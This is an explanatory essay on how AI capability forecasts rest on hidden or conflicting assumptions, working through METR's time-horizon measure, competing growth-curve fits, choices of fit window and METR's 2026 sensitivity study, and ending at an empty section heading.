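# Finding hidden and conflicting assumptions in forecasts of AI capability

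## What a capability forecast assumes, and when two forecasts conflict

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at some later date. Forecasters may survey experts, run platforms where people predict or bet on dated questions, estimate when there will be enough computing power to train a system of a given ability, or extend a curve fitted to past test results. Their answers differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, reports median dates of about 2033 from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. Both dates are for some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the review uses for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

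Each forecast date depends on the forecaster's choices about which past years to count, which curve to draw, and how much computing power to expect. A choice is a hidden assumption if it affects the result but neither the forecast's headline nor its text states it. Two forecasters can make contradictory assumptions and still predict the same year, or make compatible assumptions and predict different years.

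### The parts of a forecast

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a projection that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. To check such a sentence, a reviewer has to break it into separate claims.

The *target* is what the forecaster wants to know about, here capability. The *measure* is the number used to represent it. The projection uses a doubling every seven months and data from 2019 to 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the same rate for the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. If the projection's rate comes from that paper, the projection assumes that a system which handles tasks twice as long is twice as capable. In a note on the measure's limits nine months after the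 paper, METR warns against a similar assumption, that doubling the time horizon doubles the degree of automation, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human labour to fix.

A forecast also depends on the *data* and the *fit window*, the span of past dates the forecaster fits the curve to. METR's paper gives a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019 and adds that the trend may have sped up since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the original plot, presumably from the later stretch of data. Over three years, the measure grows by a factor of 35 if it doubles every seven months and 512 if it doubles every four.

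The *growth function* is the mathematical curve used to extrapolate past progress. The *inputs* that drive this progress are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), training data, and better algorithms. A curve fitted to test results includes none of these inputs, so anyone who extends it assumes that they will keep growing as they did during the fitted period, or that something else will make up for any slowdown.

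A forecast may also include a *condition*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many tests to score models on a single scale and finds that the best ones improve by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the top score would rise by 1.65 units over three years, to around 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this a naive extrapolation and notes that it could fail if growth in compute slows or AI systems speed up AI research. The sentence with the 5,000-fold figure includes no such condition.

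A forecast also has a *reach*, the time between the last data point and the forecast date. A longer reach magnifies small differences in the assumed doubling time. METR puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. After one year, a six-month doubling time gives growth by a factor of 4 and a seven-month doubling time gives 3.3. After five years, the factors are 1,024 and 380.

### Time horizon, scaling law and effective compute

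To find a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software and research, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve passes through 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists the 80% time horizon, which is shorter. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. That figure refers to the time people need, not how long o3 can work alone, and models usually finish a task much faster than people do. The figure also does not apply to other kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

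A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's error to its size, training data or training compute. In its simplest form, error = A · C^(−b), where C is training compute and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each doubling of compute then cuts the error by the same fraction. With an illustrative b of 0.05, one doubling removes about 3.4% of the error and ten doublings remove about 29%. The law predicts error, so a forecaster who wants to predict abilities also needs a link between error and ability. Sarma and colleagues describe that link as unclear for general intelligence.

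Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples on the same hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. The report also cites an estimate of 6 for the algorithmic factor. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly product to 22.5, which makes the total after ten years about a thousand times larger.

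### Four growth functions

We don't yet know how growth in effective compute translates into growth in capabilities. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities, or faster growth if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Here, y is the measure of capability, y₀ is its value today, and t is the number of years from now.

- Linear growth adds the same amount each year: y = y₀ + a·t.
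- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time d: y = y₀ · 2^(t/d).
- Superexponential growth has a doubling time that shrinks as it proceeds. One form is y = y₀ / (1 − t/T)^k, which climbs without limit as t approaches T.
- Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling K: y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · e^(−r·t)). It rises almost exponentially, bends at an inflection point where y is half of K, and levels off.

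All four curves start at 1 and roughly double in the first year. Each doubling of the superexponential curve takes 10% less time than the one before, so T = 10 and k = 6.58. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 64 and r = 0.69.

| Years from now | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
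| 4 | 5 | 16 | 29 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 415 | 32 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 39,700 | 51 |

METR says that the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A single reading that falls exactly on the exponential curve would be 8 in year three, with a range from 4 to 16. All four curves lie within that range, with the straight line at its edge. In year four the reading would be 16, with a range from 8 to 32, which rules out the straight line but not the other three curves, although those differ by a factor of several hundred within another four years. A long series of readings distinguishes the curves better than a single one, but much of the evidence needed to tell them apart is not yet available. This leaves room for dispute over the shape of METR's own trend, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that it is logistic.

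The superexponential column has no entry for year ten because the formula gives no finite value there. Genewein and colleagues note that in real, finite systems some friction usually slows growth long before that point and turns the curve into an S. So a superexponential forecast for the next five years and a forecast of a plateau within thirty may describe the same path. That path would be S-shaped but not logistic, since a logistic curve's doubling time lengthens from the start. Superexponential forecasts also depend heavily on how fast the doubling time shrinks. METR reports that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this rate alone can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

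Whether a forecast is linear depends on the scale. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. A linear rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in hours, so a linear forecast in points may be consistent with an exponential forecast in hours.

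### Disagreement, incompatibility and shared assumptions

Many forecasts that seem to conflict are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

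Two forecasts can also be about different questions because they use different measures. Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts the figure, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale for the same success rate run to hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Naam calls the charts wrong in his title but grants that they may be correct about success on a benchmark. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), deals with the same gap and includes tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. The benchmark and workplace figures can both be true, but a forecaster who uses the benchmark figure to predict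 how soon AI will automate research assumes that the two move together.

Forecasts can also conflict because people disagree about a fact, such as how much of the recent acceleration in AI progress came from AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises what METR concluded after examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though it called that share very uncertain. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration,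 and that they leave open how much came from AI. Better evidence could settle the question. METR saw more of that evidence than any other outsider, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the material METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check the estimate. A forecast that assumes a shrinking doubling time is easier to defend if AI use drives the acceleration. If spending drives it, the faster pace will last only as long as spending keeps growing.

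The parties to that dispute know what they disagree about. Incompatible assumptions, which cannot all be true together, can go unnoticed, whether they come from two or more forecasts or from parts of a single one. Suppose the best system today has a time horizon of 10 hours, and three analysts write about a system with a time horizon of 160 hours, which is roughly a month of work and four doublings away.

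- The cost analyst assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes ten times more effective compute. The one-month system will need 10,000 times today's amount.
- The supply analyst assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year. In four years there will be 10,000 times today's amount.
- The trend analyst assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months. The one-month system will arrive in sixteen months.

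The supply analyst's rate comes from Google DeepMind's report, the trend analyst's comes from the press account of METR's plot, and the cost analyst's is invented. None of these rates is absurd, and any two can hold together. Cost and supply imply one doubling a year. Cost and trend imply that effective compute grows a thousandfold a year, which is hard to believe but not contradictory. Supply and trend imply that a tenfold increase in compute produces three doublings. But all three cannot hold together, because the trend forecast has three doublings a year where cost and supply imply one. A reader who compares the forecasts in pairs will miss this conflict. It is also hard to see from the headlines, because one gives a quantity needed, one a quantity available and one a date. A planner who budgets from the cost and supply forecasts and sets deadlines from the trend forecast will expect the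 system almost three years before there is enough compute to build it.

The arithmetic doesn't show which analyst is wrong, and both may be right if the tenfold rate is an average over a decade and the four-month doubling describes a short burst. Readers therefore have to account for differences in question, measure and period before concluding that two forecasts contradict each other.

All three analysts also assume that a time horizon of 160 hours means the same sort of thing as one of 10 hours. METR is doubtful about extrapolations to such lengths because the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Comparing the three forecasts would not reveal this assumption, because they all share it. If a shared assumption is false, every forecast that relies on it fails. Sarma and colleagues state openly that their analysis largely assumes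 the present course of investment, scaling and improvement will persist, and they list what could end it, including a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Their description of forecasting methods as independent of one another deserves the same scrutiny.

The distinctions matter because each kind of conflict needs a different remedy. Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They write that people who use the same definitions and information, have similar training and work in the same organisations still reach very different conclusions. This is their judgement from a literature they say they did not survey systematically, and they do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The review also defines one of its own terms inconsistently. Its summary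 defines "high-level machine intelligence", the target behind the survey date of 2047, as machines that outperform humans at every task. Its second chapter defines it as systems that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and Sarma and colleagues list conflated concepts and inconsistent terminology among the recurring faults they had to correct, so they may have missed this one.

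Such slips can affect policy advice. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. To address the disagreement that definitions do not explain, Sarma and colleagues call for outsiders to stress-test the influential models by replicating the results, challenging the core assumptions, varying the inputs to see how far the dates move, and comparing predictions with outcomes as these come in. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Finally, they ask for a common record of the parameter choices in the leading models, so that a researcher who finds two dates twenty years apart can look up which assumption explains the difference.

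## Which growth curve fits METR's time horizons

Once METR has estimated a time horizon for each AI model, it takes a second step to get its trend. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against the models' release dates:

log(horizon) = α + β · (release date)

A straight line in logarithms is an exponential curve in minutes, with a doubling time of log 2 / β. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the line is fitted to 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and has a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, rebuilt the first step with more flexible statistics. They note that the exponential pattern is an empirical finding, because release dates enter only at the second step, and they do not challenge it. The dispute is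 about whether a straight line is the right curve for the second step and which year it should start from.

### The curves METR tried

METR compared the exponential curve with a linear curve and a hyperbolic curve, which grows superexponentially. Both fitted badly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation. METR also considered a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, a logistic curve, and random-process models that can diverge to infinity. It adopted none of these because it judged that the extra parameters would probably overfit data from so few AI models.

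The paper argues that the early part of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential, and that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's tracker page makes a different claim, that the logistic curve is a poor fit because growth in the time horizon has not slowed. But if the early part of a logistic curve resembles an exponential, it will fit about as well as one, and the problem is that the data do not determine its ceiling. METR's preference for the exponential is therefore partly a preference for the simpler curve, which readers cannot tell from the headline doubling time.

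### A bend in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani dated 9 February 2026, fits a logistic curve, the option METR had set aside. It uses METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by this account the fastest growth was already over. The preprint says that METR found an inflection point far in the future and that the new result contradicts this. But the appendix it cites, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, gives no such date. The appendix includes the same remark that a plateau is impossible to predict.

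The preprint also offers a reason to expect a bend. Its second model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part covers what a language model gains from size, data and ordinary training. The reasoning part applies only to models trained to work through a problem step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1 series in late 2024. When both parts follow logistic curves, the base part has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that this flattening is an assumption, since their model has to plateau unless a new breakthrough arrives. They interpret METR's exponential as an implicit assumption that breakthroughs will keep coming.

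They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with inflection points spaced α apart. Between the first inflection and the last, the logarithm of ability is roughly −(α/2)(k − x/α)², where x is time. Ability's growth rate is then k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. METR's horizons appear to have sped up on a logarithmic scale since 2024. The simplified version cannot reproduce this, but the fitted version can because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

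The preprint compares five curves by their mean squared error. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Two-part, logistic | Likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | Error in logarithms | 340 | 18 min |
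| Two-part, flexible spline | Likelihood of task results | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part, exponential | Likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 min |

The plain logistic curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted to minimise the error measure used for the ranking. The bottom row shows how much this matters. The two-part exponential becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could not have the larger error if both had been fitted to minimise error in minutes, yet its error is eight times larger.

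Ge, Bastani and Bastani themselves call the comparison unfair for this reason. They add that they scored every curve on the same models they had fitted it to, and that their curves have more parameters than METR's. METR's exponential has two, the plain logistic three and the two-part logistic six. They say they aim to show that a plateau is plausible. In the abstract they go further and claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, but the evidence in the table is not enough to establish this.

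### Error in minutes or in doublings

The fit puts the inflection in June 2025 because of the scale on which it measures error. The effect of that choice shows in the curve's ceiling, which is twice the curve's height on the inflection date. On METR's original task suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them to the inflection date, 6 June, gives about 103 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes.

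A logistic curve with that ceiling, that inflection date and a growth rate of 0.8% a day passes within 12 minutes of all five of the 2025 models, so it should be close to the published fit. It gives a horizon of 18 seconds for the first GPT-4 in March 2023, where METR measured 5.4 minutes, and about an eighth of a millisecond for GPT-2, where METR measured two seconds. The GPT-2 figure is too low by a factor of 16,000, but its squared error is only about 0.001 square minutes, while the curve's ten-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a squared error of 100. Measured in doublings, the GPT-2 error is much larger, at 14 doublings compared with less than a tenth of one for Codex-Max.

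Fitting in minutes therefore has much the same effect as using a short fit window, because the early models stay in the dataset but have almost no influence on the curve.

A forecaster who cares about how much labour AI can replace has a reason to fit the curve in minutes, since an extra hour is worth the same at any horizon length. But least squares works best when all the measurements are about equally uncertain, and METR's are not when expressed in minutes. METR (2026) gives an interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and one about 40 times as wide, 81 to 411 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As ratios the two are similar, with the upper end about four times the lower for GPT-4 and five times for Codex-Max. So a logarithmic scale suits the measurement error, and fitting in minutes gives most weight to the horizons that METR knows least precisely in minutes.

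On a logarithmic scale, the case for an early plateau mostly disappears. A logistic curve can only bend downwards on that scale, because its doubling time keeps lengthening, but METR's data bend upwards. On the original suite, the doubling time was 196 days for data since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithms would therefore fit best with a ceiling so high that the curve was practically exponential. The preprint's fit did reflect a real slowdown, though. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time on the original suite lengthened to about 247 days, and a fit to the horizons in minutes depends mostly on that stretch.

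Plotting time horizons on a logarithmic scale is also a choice. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot. They also estimate each AI's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For the tasks METR has, a straight line in log time is therefore close to a straight line in estimated ability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this should continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

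*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, goes further, arguing that the exponential follows almost automatically from METR's fitting method. Its author recovered the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, not which tasks it had passed. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves for the first step also produce an exponential. The employee attributed this to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate.

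If that is right, the exponential in hours and the straight line in test scores are the same observation. One commenter gave scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the horizon roughly tripled. The trend would still have flattened if scores had stopped rising for a year. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line must end on any fixed set of tasks, even if AI keeps improving.

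### The implied ceiling against later measurements

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. That estimate was above 206 minutes, but its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it alone could not rule out the ceiling.

The 2026 measurements use METR's revised suite, which raised the estimates for recent models, so the ceiling has to be recalculated. On the revised suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. Interpolating between them to 6 June gives 163 minutes, and therefore a ceiling of 326 minutes, or about 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, had nearly reached it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, more than twice the ceiling. If that estimate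 were too high by a factor of two, METR's usual error, the horizon would be six hours, still slightly above the ceiling.

This makes a ceiling near five hours very hard to defend, but the seven-month exponential also did badly. Starting from GPT-2's two seconds and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have been about 4.5 hours in February 2026. The preprint's two-part model gave a similar projection for that date. The measured value was well above both projections, so the logistic curve's failure is little evidence for METR's long-run trend line. A logistic curve with a higher ceiling could still fit the new data.

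The two-part model, unlike the exponential, predicts a plateau after July 2026, which is harder to check. METR's plot ends two months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's current tasks.

### Four shapes that fit the same past

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026 tested how many different curves fit the data. It estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together, on a scale where ability corresponds to the logarithm of human time. It models average ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve. The straight line is equivalent to METR's exponential. The quadratic and the power law turned out to be superexponential, and the saturating curve levels off.

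On METR's revised suite, with data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the four shapes fit almost equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts each observation when fitted without it, differed by about six points at most. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities of success, was 0.067 for all four. But their forecasts are very different. The saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years roughly 1.7 years later than an even mix of the two superexponential shapes.

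The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores hardly test the growth curves. The reanalysis lets each AI's ability depart from the average trend. If the scores come from leaving out one task result at a time, as is usual, the AI's other results already show how able it is, and the growth curve over release dates adds little to the prediction. A harder test would leave out all the newest models and use each curve to predict their results. The near-tie does show that predicting task results well is no reason to trust a particular extrapolation.

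A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier trend poorly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. When the older models were added to the reanalysis, the gap between the scores shrank to about three points. The older data introduced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Its author preferred to leave them out, doubting that such early points are useful for forecasting. The disagreement about shape therefore becomes one about which period to fit. Data from 2019 help to choose between curves only if the same process was driving progress then and now.

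### Which years to count

METR's January 2026 release gives doubling times for three fit windows on the revised suite. The first fit also uses estimates from the original suite for models before 2023. The table shows when a 12-hour horizon at the beginning of February 2026 would reach 167 hours, a working month. That takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time needed | 167 hours reached |
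|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 746 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 337 days | January 2027 |

The dates are 13 months apart, although the starting point, the growth function and the target are the same in every row.

The example also combines a 12-hour figure from after a correction to METR's calculations with doubling times from before it. METR made the correction on 3 March 2026, and it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. The window from 2024 spans roughly six doublings, so its doubling time would lengthen by perhaps 5%, which moves the January date by two or three weeks. For the longer windows, Poleg, who charts METR's later results file, reports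 doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, which give January 2028 and June 2027. In this example, the mismatch affects the forecast date far less than the choice of window does.

METR's paper makes a similar comparison, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Halving that figure delays a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Fox concludes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should worry more about the slope than about whether the latest horizon is 12 or 16 hours. In the table above, starting from 16 hours would bring the dates forward by five to twelve weeks.

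The starting point can still matter when the newest model is far from the trend. The table extends each trend from the latest measurement. If a forecaster instead extends the trend since 2019 from the trend line's value in February 2026, about 4.5 hours, it reaches 167 hours in November 2028, nine months later than in the table. A forecaster who starts from the newest model assumes that its lead over the trend is permanent, while one who starts from the line assumes that the lead will vanish. Readers can't tell which assumption a forecast makes if it gives only a doubling time and a date.

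When METR first restricted its data to models from 2024, it got a doubling time of about three months and judged that an extrapolation would not be robust. In its current paper, METR has low confidence in a trend based only on the seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. The paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon is mid-2029, but the 2024–2025 trend puts half the probability in 2027 or earlier. The paper's main range starts in mid-2028, but it ends in mid-2031 in the introduction and in mid-2030 in the closing discussion.

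More data have since strengthened the case that growth sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January release, the first signs of this rested on only six data points. The post estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, which falls between the rates for the two shorter windows.

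*METR Time Horizons* nonetheless predicts that growth will slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the outcomes of their own attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's paper also says that training models to act over many steps may have been a one-time boost, but considers it more likely that such training will raise the growth rate. The preprint's two-part model similarly treats reasoning as a boost, but one followed by a plateau. So people who agree on the cause of the acceleration can still disagree about whether growth will continue at the new rate, return to the old one or stop. Extending the 88.6-day trend to 2027 assumes that growth will continue at the new rate.

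*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends two trends, one from 2019 and one from 2023, to horizons of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It repeats each fit on 10,000 resampled sets of models and states that the resulting bands reflect variation among the models but not uncertainty about the tasks. It also fits the trend to earlier models only and compares the predictions with later measurements, a kind of test the Bayesian scores lack.

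But it follows METR's rule and leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Measurements above that limit are unreliable, but the rule removes only high values. If two models released on the same day have true horizons of 14 and 20 hours, the fit includes only the first. As more models pass the limit, the fitted line will tend to flatten even if progress does not slow. A statistical method that treats the excluded horizons as "at least 16 hours" would keep some of the information.

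Because of the same limit, METR's series can't show which window was right. The trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 imply horizons of about 29, 45 and 84 hours by 7 October 2026, and all three had passed 16 hours by the end of April.

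## How changes to a test change the trend it shows

Each point on METR's trend line is also an estimate. It summarises hundreds of passes and failures, and it depends on which tasks METR included, how it scored them and which curve it fitted to the results. METR (2026) tested many of these choices in March 2026, shortly after finding a mistake in its fit.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

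METR's suite at that time had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then assumes that the chance of success, p, depends on the task's length in human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR looks for the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely, which means maximising this sum over all tasks:

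Σ w · [S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p)]

S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and w is the task's weight, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each AI model separately. To get the 95% intervals, it repeats the fit many times on resampled families, tasks and attempts.

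Solving the first formula for t gives the horizon at any success level:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes), and METR's figures imply a slope β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then 719 · (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of three hours.

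The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. As METR points out in its earlier note on the measure's limits, this means that getting better at long, hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner.

### METR's sensitivity study

On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β. This correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Such penalties, called regularisation, are used to stop a curve from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Because the weak models are mostly old and the strong ones mostly new, the mistake would have made growth look faster than it was.

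The fit is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a task and the model fails, the penalty is ten times that for a failure at even odds. Fitting reduces these penalties by flattening the curve. To show this, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve.

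METR then tried about ten other ways to fit the success rates. Some allow for failure on even the shortest tasks. One uses the same slope for every AI model, and others use a local average of the results instead of a fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared the fits by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the others. The fit with a single slope for all models had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, though several others, including the standard one, did about as well. The table shows how much the choices matter for Claude Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the study.

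| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Standard fit, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so models may have been trained on them. For most models, leaving these tasks out raises or lowers the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%, or nearly five hours, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a handful of AI research problems that are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of these problems between 86% and 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained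 on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of problem.

METR is least sure about the human times. In the revised suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the rest. According to the March study, 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are in the longest group only because their times are too high, which tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. To correct for this, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, a reduction of 36%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero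 to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps its slope, so defenders of METR's graph often argue that errors in the human times don't matter for the trend. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, replies that the errors are not uniform. He expects specialists to finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, while the short tasks leave less room for improvement. METR's noise estimate partly supports him, since an error that inflates only the newest models' horizons makes the line steeper. But the effect is modest, because a 36% cut in a horizon is about 0.64 of a doubling, or 57 days of progress at the rate since 2024 of one doubling every 89 days.

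METR concludes that most reasonable choices leave the horizons inside their 95% intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters most. The intervals allow for the choice of tasks, because METR resamples the tasks, but not for errors in the human times. They are also so wide that a horizon can change a lot and still stay inside them. Most of the alternatives lower recent 50% horizons, which is evidence that those horizons are somewhat too high, as well as a reason for wider error bars.

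### The same AI models on a new set of tasks

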